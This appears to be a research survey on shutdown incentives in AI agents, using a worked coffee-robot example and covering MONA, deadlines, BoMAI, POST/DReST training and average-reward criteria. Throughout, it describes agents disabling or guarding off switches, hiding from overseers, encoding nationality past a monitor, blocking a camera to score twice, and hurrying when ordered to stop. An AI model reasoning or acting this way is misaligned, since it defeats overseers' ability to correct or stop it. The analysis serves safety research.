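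In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions were nearly perfect, and the monitor rarely penalized it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

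The third setting was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera is supposed to end the run after the first box, but the agent can block its view and score twice. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With perfect approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in one box as intended, and agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well.

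These experiments are unusually direct evidence that the criterion matters, because the feedback stayed the same and only the horizon changed. But they are small, none included an off switch, and the researchers designed all three so that cheating over several steps would earn more reward.

### How much depends on the overseer

Removing an agent's incentive to cheat does not give it a reason to be honest. Filan notes that if the coding task had rewarded only correct tests, trivial tests would have scored as well as thorough ones, and a short-sighted model might have written either. Lindner agrees that the language model grading the tests probably rewarded thoroughness as well as correctness, and says the team didn't run a version that rewarded only correctness. He considers rewarding thoroughness realistic because a human judge would also find trivial tests odd.

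Filan also raises an argument from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and a person approves the first paragraph after imagining how the book will turn out. If the person imagines a bestseller and overlooks the propaganda in it, the approval rewards the first step of a bad long-term plan. This can happen even if the AI doesn't look ahead at all, because the person's approval is based on a prediction about the finished book.

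Suppose the coffee robot has γ = 0, and the overseer's approval equals the discounted number of cups the overseer expects to follow, with a discount factor of 0.99. Working then scores 0.1 for immediate coffee plus 4.93 for approval, while disabling the switch scores 0 plus 9.90. The robot disables its switch despite having γ = 0, because the approval it receives now includes the value of future cups.

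An overseer who objects to tampering has much more influence under MONA. An ordinary robot with γ = 0.99 gains 4.87 by disabling the switch, so a one-off penalty must exceed that to deter it. A MONA robot gains nothing later from disabling the switch, so the overseer only has to score disabling slightly lower than working.

This works only if the approval does not depend on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the trained model learned to pass nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. At the extreme, if the overseer waits for the final outcome and scores each step by it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

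Approval from a trained program is harder to get right. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, first checked the released data for the grid task. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs, while with MONA and perfect approval it never cheated and did the job properly in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a trained classifier. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the job properly in only 11.9% of runs. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it probably hadn't learned enough. We don't yet know whether cheating would return with longer training.

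Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge other gaps in *MONA*, a blog post about the work. The method does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answer to each test. It also does not guarantee short-sighted goals. A model might still choose a step that commits its later selves to some aim of its own, even though training gave it no incentive to do so. Some small agents trained with γ = 0 have learned to act for the sake of later episodes. Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on AI systems that fake good behaviour, thinks that training for long-term goals makes such aims more likely, even when the training episodes are short. Far-sighted approval may be a form of this training.

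MONA also reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommended in 2025 that developers reserve MONA for much more capable systems, or for cases where they could not tolerate even rare hidden failures. Thorstad likewise thinks that technical solutions to the shutdown problem in general reduce performance a lot. He argues that researchers should find out how strongly AI systems would resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept that loss.

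## Deadlines and indifference to running time

Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards, but never to zero. A designer can instead set a time after which no reward counts, which limits how much future reward the agent has to protect. A more radical option is to build an agent that is indifferent to how long it runs.

### A shutdown timer

In 2022 David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known online as davidad, proposed a shutdown timer as a partial answer to Russell's coffee argument. The agent earns its ordinary rewards until a time limit. If it is still running after that, it receives a penalty larger than the total reward it could have earned.

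Suppose the reward on each step lies between 0 and R, the limit is T steps and the penalty is K. A run that ends in time totals at least 0, and a run that goes past the limit totals at most TR − K. If K is larger than TR, every run that ends in time has a higher total than every run that doesn't, so an agent with a sure way to shut itself down in time will do so. For example, if a coffee robot earns 1 per cup, makes at most one cup per step and has a limit of 100 steps, a penalty of 200 means that a late run totals at most −100.

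The argument is weaker when shutdown might fail by chance. If working through the last step earns the robot an extra 0.1 cups on average but adds a 0.01% chance of shutting down late, the expected penalty is only 0.02, so the robot takes the risk. Dalrymple acknowledged that the proof might need a stronger assumption, that for anything the agent could do, it has an alternative with the same outside effects that is certain to shut it down.

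A reward tied to the clock doesn't cause the changes of plan that Lattimore and Hutter describe, because its weight depends on the date, not on how far away the date is. An agent that plans on Monday to stop on Friday still has reason to stop when Friday comes. It also has no reason to tamper with its clock, since tampering would make it run late.

But the timer gives the agent no reason to accept being switched off early. Dalrymple's example is a robot with 10 minutes to fold laundry. If taking over the world requires at least a day, the robot has no reason to start. But if it could secure itself against interference in 2 minutes, it might do so if it expected a more than 20% chance of being switched off early, because securing itself takes a fifth of its time. That figure assumes that a robot switched off early gets no credit for laundry it has already folded. If it keeps the credit, and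 a switch-off is equally likely at any moment, a robot that is switched off loses half its time on average, so the threshold rises to 40%.

### The coffee robot with T steps left

Suppose the coffee robot earns 1 for every cup it delivers in its remaining T steps, with no discounting. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects to deliver

q(1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p = 10(1 − 0.99ᵀ)

cups. If it disables the switch first, it expects 0.1(T − 1). With 14 steps left, leaving the switch alone is slightly better, at 1.313 cups against 1.300. With 15 steps left, disabling it is very slightly better, at 1.400 against 1.399. A robot that starts with 100 steps therefore disables the switch immediately, while one that first finds the switch with 10 steps left ignores it.

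| Chance of switch-off per step (p) | Steps left from which disabling pays, reward for every cup | Steps left from which disabling pays, reward for one cup only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 143 | 46 |

Under discounting, the robot with only one cup to deliver had to look further ahead before disabling the switch was worthwhile. A deadline reverses the order. A cup that arrives just before the deadline counts as much as one that arrives immediately, so losing a step matters little when the robot has more time than it needs. As the deadline moves further away, this objective approaches one that counts only eventual success, under which Russell's claim holds for every p above zero.

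The second machine is worth having when 0.2(T − N) is more than 0.1T, so N must be below T/2. With 100 steps left, the robot would wait up to 49 steps for the machine and spend up to 36 steps disabling the switch. With a discount factor whose effective horizon was 100 steps, both figures were 68. A deadline therefore allows somewhat less preparation than a discount factor with the same nominal horizon, but it still allows plenty.

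If the robot has only one cup to deliver, it will wait for up to about 53% of its remaining time. With 20 steps left, a ten-step wait raises its chance of delivering from 87.8% to 89.3%. With 1,000 steps left, it would still wait more than 500 steps, although its chance of failure without the second machine is already below one in 10⁴⁵. A tiny penalty for effort would remove the incentive to wait for so small a gain, just as it removed the incentive to check endlessly.

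### Ways around the time limit

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected that the laundry robot might trade with agents that have no time limit. It could build a long-lasting AI to gather resources, and promise those resources to anyone who helped with the laundry in the next 10 minutes. Dalrymple accepted this. The timer doesn't itself create a long-term incentive, but it can't cancel incentives that come from other agents. Another commenter added that short-lived agents whose lifetimes overlap might trade with one another in a chain, and so together pursue power over a long period.

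A related objection is that an agent with a time limit has no reason to build helpers that share the limit. If a helper with no limit were slightly easier to build, the coffee robot would build it, because nothing the helper did after the deadline would affect the robot's reward. A designer could count the robot as still running until all its helpers had stopped, but would then need a definition of "helper" that the robot couldn't get around.

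Uncertainty about the time can make a robot continue past the limit or stop before it, depending on the objective. If the objective ignores rewards after the limit, a robot that suspects its clock is fast has reason to continue after the clock shows the limit, because further rewards may still count. If the objective instead imposes a penalty of 200 for lateness and the robot gains 0.1 cups per step, it should stop as soon as the chance of running over on the next step exceeds 0.05%.

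The agent might also doubt whether its shutdown had worked, and arrange for something to complete it. Dalrymple replied that this would rarely be worth the effort if the penalty was moderate. For the coffee robot, a one-in-a-million chance of failing to shut down lowers the expected score by 0.0002 cups if the penalty is 200, far less than the value of a step of work. If the penalty is a billion, it lowers the expected score by 1,000 cups, so the robot would spend its whole run making sure it shuts down. A commenter pointed out that an agent that finishes its task early has no other use for its time, and may pursue even tiny improvements. Dalrymple thought an additional preference for using little energy might help.

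These arguments apply to a deadline in the objective, which may work very differently from a deadline in an instruction. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) told language-model agents partway through programming tasks that they had used 95% of their token budget (a limit on how much text they could process) and must stop immediately. One model, Kimi K3, responded that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Such reactions were rare, but they show that an agent can treat an order to stop as a reason to hurry.

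### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) combine short episodes with physical isolation. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent maximizes only the reward for the current episode. The episode ends if the operator leaves the room.

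BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward. Power outside the room is therefore useless to it, even if it can work out how to get it. The room also cuts it off from Wentworth's trading partners, except for the operator.

This reasoning assumes that the agent understands its situation correctly. BoMAI learns a model of the world from experience, and a false model might predict its past rewards just as well as a true one. For example, BoMAI might believe that its reward depends on a number that someone outside can change after the door opens, which would give it a reason to influence that person.

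Cohen and colleagues deal with this by giving less initial weight to models that need more computer memory. They assume that an accurate model in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than the true model of the agent's situation. If so, designers can make it as likely as they want that BoMAI will eventually use only harmless models by setting a severe enough memory penalty. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes acts in its place.

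The memory assumption is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This supports the general idea that larger systems need larger models, but doesn't test the assumption itself. The proof covers only the agent's eventual behavior, but the researchers expect the agent to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. BoMAI also needs far too much computation for anyone to build.

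BoMAI still has incentives inside the room. It gains from convincing the operator, whether or not its answers are correct. It also has a reason to keep the operator from leaving early, because it would then get no reward for the rest of the episode. It might threaten to cause harm outside unless it receives a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving, so the agent could hardly make one credible.

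### Why indifference is fragile

Both designs leave the agent with a reason to keep running until its deadline. To remove that reason, a designer would have to make the agent indifferent to when it shuts down, and Thornley's three theorems suggest why this is difficult.

An agent with a preference about its shutdown button will act on that preference, and a more patient agent will give up more to do so. The remaining theorem suggests that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

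For example, when the coffee robot had one cup to deliver and disabling the switch took no time, only a penalty of exactly 10 made it indifferent. If someone moves the kitchen closer, so that the job takes nine steps on average, the same penalty gives the robot a reason to disable the switch.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that theorems like these all assume complete preferences. If an agent with complete preferences lacks a preference between two options, slightly improving one makes the agent prefer it. People often aren't like this. Someone who can't choose between a job in Rome and a job in Oslo will probably still be undecided if the Oslo job pays one euro more.

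### Preferences between runs of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, specifically "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens in one run up to shutdown. The agent may prefer ten cups to five in a 100-step run, but it has no preference between any 100-step run and any 200-step run, however many cups each contains.

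A POST agent has no preference between different running times, which here means that it would choose between them at random. Thornley argues that it still wouldn't resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Its actions only change the probabilities of different running times, and if it has no preference between those running times, it has no reason to give anything up to change their probabilities. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions lead to this behaviour, called neutrality.

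The following table applies the idea to the coffee robot, assuming that disabling the switch still leaves a tiny chance of the robot being switched off. Each entry is the average number of cups for a run of exactly the given length.

| Length of run | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Spend 20 steps acquiring a second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 40 steps | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
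| 100 steps | 10.0 | 9.9 | 16.0 |

Disabling the switch gives fewer cups for any given run length. It helps only by making long runs more likely, which a neutral agent doesn't value. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, whatever the value of p. If it had a deadline instead, it would disable the switch when enough time was left.

The second machine is worse in short runs and better in long ones, so neutrality alone doesn't determine the choice. In Thornley's stronger version, the agent maximizes expected utility while treating the probabilities of different running times as fixed. If the designer bases those probabilities on a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the coffee robot will wait up to 68 steps for a second machine, as it did with γ = 0.99. POST can therefore remove the incentive to disable the switch while leaving the incentive to acquire resources intact.

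Including the switch's risk in the discount factor gave the robot the same incentives, but only until it learned from experience that disabling the switch prolongs its runs. A POST agent can have no reason to disable the switch even if it knows this from the start.

### Training for neutrality

Thornley's training method uses Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent repeats the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts. In attempt number i, collecting a coin of value c earns

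λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length.

Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same value, 1, before the other factor is applied, even if the long run contains far more coins. The other factor lowers the reward for a length the agent has chosen too often. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two available lengths three times and the shorter once, the factor is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't remember its earlier choices. It does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as much as it can in each run.

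*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tested this on simple agents that moved around a small grid. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with new designs. Each grid contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers scored neutrality from 0, if the agent always chose the same run length, to 1, if it chose two lengths equally often. Usefulness was the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length of its run.

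With two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, agents trained with ordinary rewards had neutrality scores of 0, while those trained with DReST scored 0.75 and 0.77. On grids the agents hadn't trained on, DReST also raised usefulness from 0.67 to 0.74 with PPO and from 0.64 to 0.74 with A2C, though agents trained with ordinary rewards were more useful on the training grids. The researchers hadn't expected the improvement and suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

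A later version of the study, *Towards shutdownable agents*, applied DReST to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In training, the models chose between better and worse runs of two lengths. They then answered 500 test questions of a different kind, in which they could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. This trade always raised the expected score, so a model that maximized its expected score would accept it and a neutral model would not.

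| Model | Neutrality score | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Questions on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.009 | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 0.998 | 30% | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 0.709 | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 0.999 | 23% | 0% |

This is encouraging, because the models were trained only on choices with certain outcomes and tested on choices with uncertain ones. But a model that picks answers according to the probabilities it assigns them would still give up some of its score to influence its shutdown in about a quarter to a third of cases, and the theory requires that it never do so. Llama also generalized too broadly, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score however long it ran.

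In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to get a longer run. With DReST, it did so 47% of the time, down from 91%. A coin toss would give a similar rate, so this result alone is weak evidence that the model had become neutral.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad objects that POST sacrifices too much performance. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many extra coins the longer run contains. The agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley expects the performance loss to be smaller outside such puzzles, because an agent there can't simply choose its running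 time and can still make long-term investments.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent managing a user's money can get $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and stealing makes an early shutdown very likely. The agent steals because stealing leaves more money in the account for any given running time. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft.

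Another objection is that people can obstruct an agent without shutting it down. If somebody locks the kitchen, the coffee robot delivers fewer cups at every running time, so a neutral robot has as much reason to break the lock as any other. One commenter on the proposal worried that an agent that expected obstruction might secretly take precautions against it, and might even learn to resist shutdown as a result. Thornley replied that secrecy would help only if people would obstruct the agent without switching it off. They would probably just switch it off, so a neutral agent has little to gain from secrecy.

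A neutral robot's behavior depends on how shutdown is defined. Thornley suggests defining it as the receipt of a specific signal, so that the robot will still take care not to be hit by a car. Under that definition, cutting the robot's power without sending the signal is also an obstacle rather than a shutdown, so the robot would have a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even though it would leave its off switch alone.

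## Average reward over an endless run

MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 12* explains that when an agent is judged by its long-run average reward, or gain, the cost it incurs up to any fixed time makes no difference, and only its state at that time matters. A deadline has the reverse effect, making everything after a certain date worthless to the agent.

### Branches with no way back

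The gain depends on which states the agent can still reach. An MDP is "communicating" if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other. The best attainable gain is then the same from every starting state, because an agent in a bad state can reach a good one in finite time.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter gives a minimal example of the opposite kind of environment. The agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. The gain is 1 or 0, and nothing the agent does later can change it. Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that the real world has irreversible branches too, such as losing an arm.

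A permanent switch-off and permanent control over the switch are both branches of this kind, but much of the theory leaves such branches out. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) assume a communicating MDP because learning agents have to explore everywhere and should not be punished for getting trapped. The assumption is sensible for studying how agents learn, but it excludes a permanent switch-off, which is the event that matters most here.

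### Any finite price

If p is above zero and the endless coffee robot leaves its switch in place, somebody will eventually switch it off. It will have delivered a finite number of cups, ten on average when p is 0.01, so its gain is 0. If it disables the switch, its gain is 0.1. Russell's claim that the robot will act "however small" the chance of a switch-off is therefore true under this criterion, even if disabling the switch takes a million steps.

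Danger does not deter the robot either. Suppose somebody can still switch it off while it is working on the switch, and the job takes 1,000 steps. Its chance of finishing is about 1 in 23,000, so its expected gain is about 0.000004. Because this is more than 0, the robot gives up the ten cups it could have delivered and makes the attempt. Zador's point about retaliation does not hold for this robot either, because even if people would destroy it 99.9% of the time for trying, the attempt would still have an expected gain of 0.0001.

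If we ignore the switch, a second machine raises the average reward per step from 0.1 to 0.2, so the robot will wait any finite number of steps for it. Only a recurring loss of reward can make the second machine not worth having. For example, if maintenance took up more than half of the robot's steps from then on, the robot would do better with one machine.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) contains a similar result about a more ordinary decision. A decision-maker accepts or rejects people without knowing how likely they are to succeed, and learns only from those it accepts. With discounting, the best policy may be to stop accepting people after enough failures. Under average reward, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting the next person (Theorem 4), because the long-term reward outweighs any short-term loss from learning.

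However, the coffee robot has this incentive only if it has a nonzero chance of running forever. Suppose that even with the switch disabled, the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of being switched off on each step. It then stops eventually whatever it does, so every policy has a gain of 0, and the robot has no incentive to disable the switch or to deliver coffee. The one-delivery version has the same problem. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, note that if a task ends in a permanent state with zero reward, every policy has a gain of 0, so the criterion ranks them all equally.

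### Temporary shutdowns

If the owner always switches the robot back on, a single pause of any length doesn't change the gain. A robot that cared only about its gain would have no reason to avoid a single year-long shutdown.

Recurring pauses do matter. With p = 0.01, the robot works for 100 steps on average before each switch-off and delivers ten cups in that time. If each pause lasts L steps, its gain is 10/(100 + L). The last column of the table shows how much of its time the robot would permanently give up to guard the switch and prevent all pauses.

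| Length of each pause | Gain with the switch in place | Share of its time the robot would spend on guarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.099 | up to about 1% |
| 10 steps | 0.091 | up to about 9% |
| 100 steps | 0.05 | up to 50% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.009 | up to about 91% |
| Permanent | 0 | anything short of 100% |

If the robot can disable the switch permanently, it will still give up any finite amount of reward to do so, even to avoid pauses of a single step. This holds only because the change is permanent. Suppose instead that people repair the switch, on average, 1,000 steps after the robot disables it, and that pauses last 100 steps. If disabling the switch takes d steps, doing so after every repair gives a gain of 100/(1,000 + d), which is better than 0.05 only if d is below 1,000.

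### Putting things off

An agent that is indifferent to delay may postpone acquiring resources forever. If we ignore the switch, the robot gets a gain of 0.2 whether it acquires the second machine now or after another million steps of work. A robot that reconsiders at every step could therefore put off the acquisition each time without ever choosing a worse option, and would end up with a gain of 0.1.

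The robot can't safely delay disabling a switch that would shut it down permanently. Each step of delay carries a 1% chance that somebody presses the switch, which lowers the robot's expected gain by 1%. Indifference to delay can therefore undermine the incentive to acquire resources without undermining the incentive for self-preservation.

A small change in the robot's policy can also double its gain. The gain is 0.2 if the robot has a one-in-a-million chance on each step of starting to acquire the machine, and 0.1 if it has no chance. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) warn in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that such jumps can make it inefficient to train an agent through small adjustments.

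Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example of postponement under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday, and it receives a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and take 100 off. If it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for the first 100. The longer its life, the later its holiday begins, and in the limit, contrary to the heading, it works forever and never receives any reward. An agent like this would keep gathering resources and never use them.

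This behaviour comes from taking the best plan for a finite life and extending that life without limit. Maximising the average does not require it. An agent could work for one day and take one off, then work two and take four off, then work three and take nine off, and so on. Its long-run average would approach 1, the highest possible.

### Bias and Blackwell optimality

The usual remedy is to break ties between policies that have the same gain. The bias of a policy is the total amount by which its rewards exceed or fall short of its gain:

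b(π) = E[(r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + (r₃ − g) + …]

If this sum keeps oscillating, the definition uses its long-run average instead. A bias-optimal policy has the largest bias among the policies with the highest gain.

If the coffee robot starts acquiring the second machine immediately, it falls short of its eventual average by 0.2 on each of the N waiting steps, so its bias is −0.2N. If it first works for another D steps, it also falls short by 0.1 on each of those, so its bias is −0.2N − 0.1D. Bias is highest at D = 0, so the robot no longer puts off acquiring the machine. But bias doesn't limit N, because it only matters between policies with equal gain. The robot would still wait a billion steps for the machine if it had to.

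Bias also gives the robot a reason to avoid a single pause. It loses ten cups on average if it is off for 100 steps, so it would give up as many as 99 steps of work to prevent that. A designer who adds this tie-breaker to stop the robot from procrastinating also makes it less tolerant of being switched off once.

Some ties remain even after comparing biases. In the one-delivery version, with the switch ignored, the robot is certain to deliver its cup whether it has one machine or two, so both policies have the same bias. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a series of further tie-breakers that Arthur Veinott developed in the 1960s. The next one favours earlier reward, so the robot acquires the second machine only if N is below 5, as in the shortest-path version.

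A policy that passes every test in the series is Blackwell-optimal. This also means that it is the best policy for every discount factor close enough to 1. The connection comes from an expansion of the discounted value V:

V(π) = g/(1 − γ) + b + e

where e shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The first term grows without limit, so the gain matters most, and the bias decides between policies with equal gain. For example, with N = 100 and γ = 0.999, acquiring the second machine is worth 0.2/0.001 − 20 = 180 according to the first two terms, and the exact value is about 181. Working with one machine is worth 100.

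Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every finite MDP has a "Blackwell discount factor", above which any optimal discounted policy is also Blackwell-optimal. For the endless robot's choice about its switch, this factor is 0.909, the threshold from the discounted case. For the second machine, it is 0.993 if N is 100 and 0.9993 if N is 1,000. A Blackwell-optimal agent is therefore patient enough for the longest worthwhile project its environment offers.

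Blackwell optimality also removes the odd result that a robot has no preference when it can only imperfectly disable its switch. When every run ends eventually, the bias is the expected total reward. Leaving the switch alone gives ten cups on average, while reducing the risk to one in a billion per step gives 100 million, so the incentive to disable the switch returns, and no finite delay outweighs it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 thesis, shows that the distinction between average and Blackwell optimality matters little for its theorem on average reward, because the two give the same probabilities for almost all reward functions.

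Agents that learn from experience can't confirm that two gains are exactly equal. In an example from Boone and Tuynman, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and another earns 2 + θ, but the first can also collect a larger reward at the start. The first is better if θ is zero, but the second is better if θ is even slightly above zero. Their algorithm treats nearly equal gains as tied and narrows its tolerance as data accumulates. Its chance of choosing the wrong policy shrinks to zero, but when θ is zero, the algorithm can never certify that it has chosen correctly.

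The coffee robot can't establish that p is exactly zero either, however long it runs without being switched off. If the robot is 99.9% sure that nobody will ever press the switch, leaving the switch alone has an expected gain of 0.0999. Disabling it has a gain of 0.1, so the robot disables it.

In some models, no policy remains the best as the agent becomes more patient. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) studies agents that know only a range for the transition probabilities and plan for the worst case. It gives an example in which the values oscillate as γ approaches 1, so no Blackwell-optimal policy exists, although an average-optimal policy does.

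### Turning an endless run into a series of errands

Bertsekas (1998), in *A New Value Iteration Method for the Average Cost Dynamic Programming Problem*, uses a close connection between average reward and shortest-path tasks. If the agent keeps returning to some reference state under every policy, we can treat each return as the end of a task. We can then guess the gain (the average reward per step), subtract the guess from every reward, and look for the policy with the highest total of these adjusted rewards before the next return. That total is positive if the guess was too low, negative if it was too high, and zero if it equals the best possible gain.

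For the robot with 100-step pauses, let the reference state be the moment when its owner switches it back on. If the robot works normally, a cycle lasts 200 steps and yields 10 cups on average. With a guess of 0.05, its total is 10 − 200 × 0.05 = 0. Now suppose it can also hide from its owner while it works, which halves the chance of a switch-off but slows deliveries to 0.09 per step. A cycle then lasts 300 steps and yields 18 cups on average, for a total of 18 − 300 × 0.05 = 3, so the guess of 0.05 was too low. With a guess of 0.06, the total is 0 for hiding and −2 for working normally, so the best gain is 0.06 and the robot hides.

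Subtracting the gain takes the same amount off the robot's reward at every step, including steps it spends switched off. A 100-step pause has a value of −6 for the robot that hides. A more productive robot loses more from a temporary switch-off.

Averaging over repeated errands can also make an agent care less about finishing each one. *Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) describes a game that pays $1 for a win and costs $1 for a loss. A cautious strategy always wins but takes 100 moves, so it earns one cent per move. A hasty strategy wins only 60% of the time but takes ten moves on average, so it earns two cents per move. The hasty strategy is therefore better over a lifetime of games, even though the cautious one is better for a single game.

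The same applies to the one-delivery robot if its owner starts a new run, with a working switch, as soon as the last one ends. Leaving the switch alone yields 0.1 cups per step. Disabling it in every run makes each delivery certain but yields only one cup per 11 steps, or 0.091 per step. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone. If restarting after a switch-off took more than ten steps, the robot would disable the switch.

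### The case for average reward

Some researchers think average reward should replace discounting in tasks with no natural end. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of routing internet packets, managing warehouse stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre. Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard reinforcement learning textbook with Andrew Barto, is a co-author of the paper.

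One argument for average reward begins with the usual definition of an optimal discounted policy, which must have the highest value in every state. Such a policy exists if an agent can store a separate choice for each state. A neural network usually can't represent every possible policy, so it may have to do worse in some states to do better in others. One policy may then be better in some states and a second policy better in others, and the definition doesn't rank them. Average reward gives each policy a single number, so it can rank any two.

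A designer could instead rank policies by their discounted value from the starting state. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the beginning of a long run, since the agent may never see its starting state again. The designer could also average the discounted values of all states, weighting each state by the share of time the agent spends there. This average equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so it ranks policies in the same order for every γ. Naik and colleagues, like Sutton and Barto in their textbook, then treat the discount factor as a setting of the learning algorithm rather than part of the task's definition.

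*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) makes the same argument and calls average reward a more principled alternative for continuing tasks. Dewanto and Gallagher also favour methods without discounting where the environment has no discount of its own. But they recommend seeking Blackwell optimality in tasks that end, because the gain, or long-run average reward, doesn't reflect what happens before the end.

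The argument is persuasive about how to define a good policy, but it doesn't address whether that policy would be safe. It also assumes that the agent's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts, which is false for a robot that somebody can switch off permanently. Dewanto and Gallagher mention "someone shutting down a robot", but as an example of a random ending that the agent can't influence, for which discounting is appropriate.

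If developers adopted average reward, an agent's incentive to resist shutdown would depend heavily on how they counted the time it spends switched off. Uribe Muriel and colleagues allow different actions to use up different amounts of time, energy or money, and define the gain as reward per unit used. Under this definition, a designer could count only the steps when the coffee robot is running.

| How the designer treats a switch-off | Gain if the robot leaves the switch alone | Gain if it disables the switch |
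|---|---|---|
| Permanent, all steps count | 0 | 0.1 |
| 100-step pauses, all steps count | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100-step pauses, only running steps count | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last row the two choices tie, and the bias favours leaving the switch alone because disabling it wastes a step. The robot might still have an incentive to get switched off when work is slow. If the kitchen closed for half of each day, being off during those hours would double the robot's average reward per running step, so it might spill coffee to get someone to switch it off. It would also still wait any finite time for a second machine.

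A program that learns by trial and error would probably not show these incentives at full strength, because it estimates its average reward from finite experience. A robot that trained for 10,000 steps could not discover from its own rewards that waiting a million steps leads to a higher average. A robot that plans with a model of its environment could work this out without having waited.

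## What the power-seeking theorems say about each criterion

The coffee robot's objective is fully specified, but people may know a good deal about a future AI system's surroundings and very little about its goal. Turner and colleagues asked what anyone can still predict in that case. They fixed the environment, considered every possible reward function, and proved results about what most of them favour. For average reward in an environment with many places to end up, it is roughly right to cite these results, as people sometimes do, as proof that nearly any goal makes an agent resist shutdown. The theorems prove much less for discounted reward, and they don't distinguish rewards from costs.

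### Visit distributions on a small graph

The paper's example is a graph with eight states. From the start, the agent can shut down and stay off forever, or it can go left or right through a corridor into a room with two positions. Once it leaves the start, it can never come back. In the right room, it can stay in either position or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in only one position, because the other forces it to step back immediately.

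A visit distribution lists how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. With γ = 0.9, an agent in the off state makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to it and none to any other state. An agent in the left-hand room can make all ten visits to the position where it can stay. It can also alternate between the two positions, making about 5.3 visits to that one and 4.7 to the other. The policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward.

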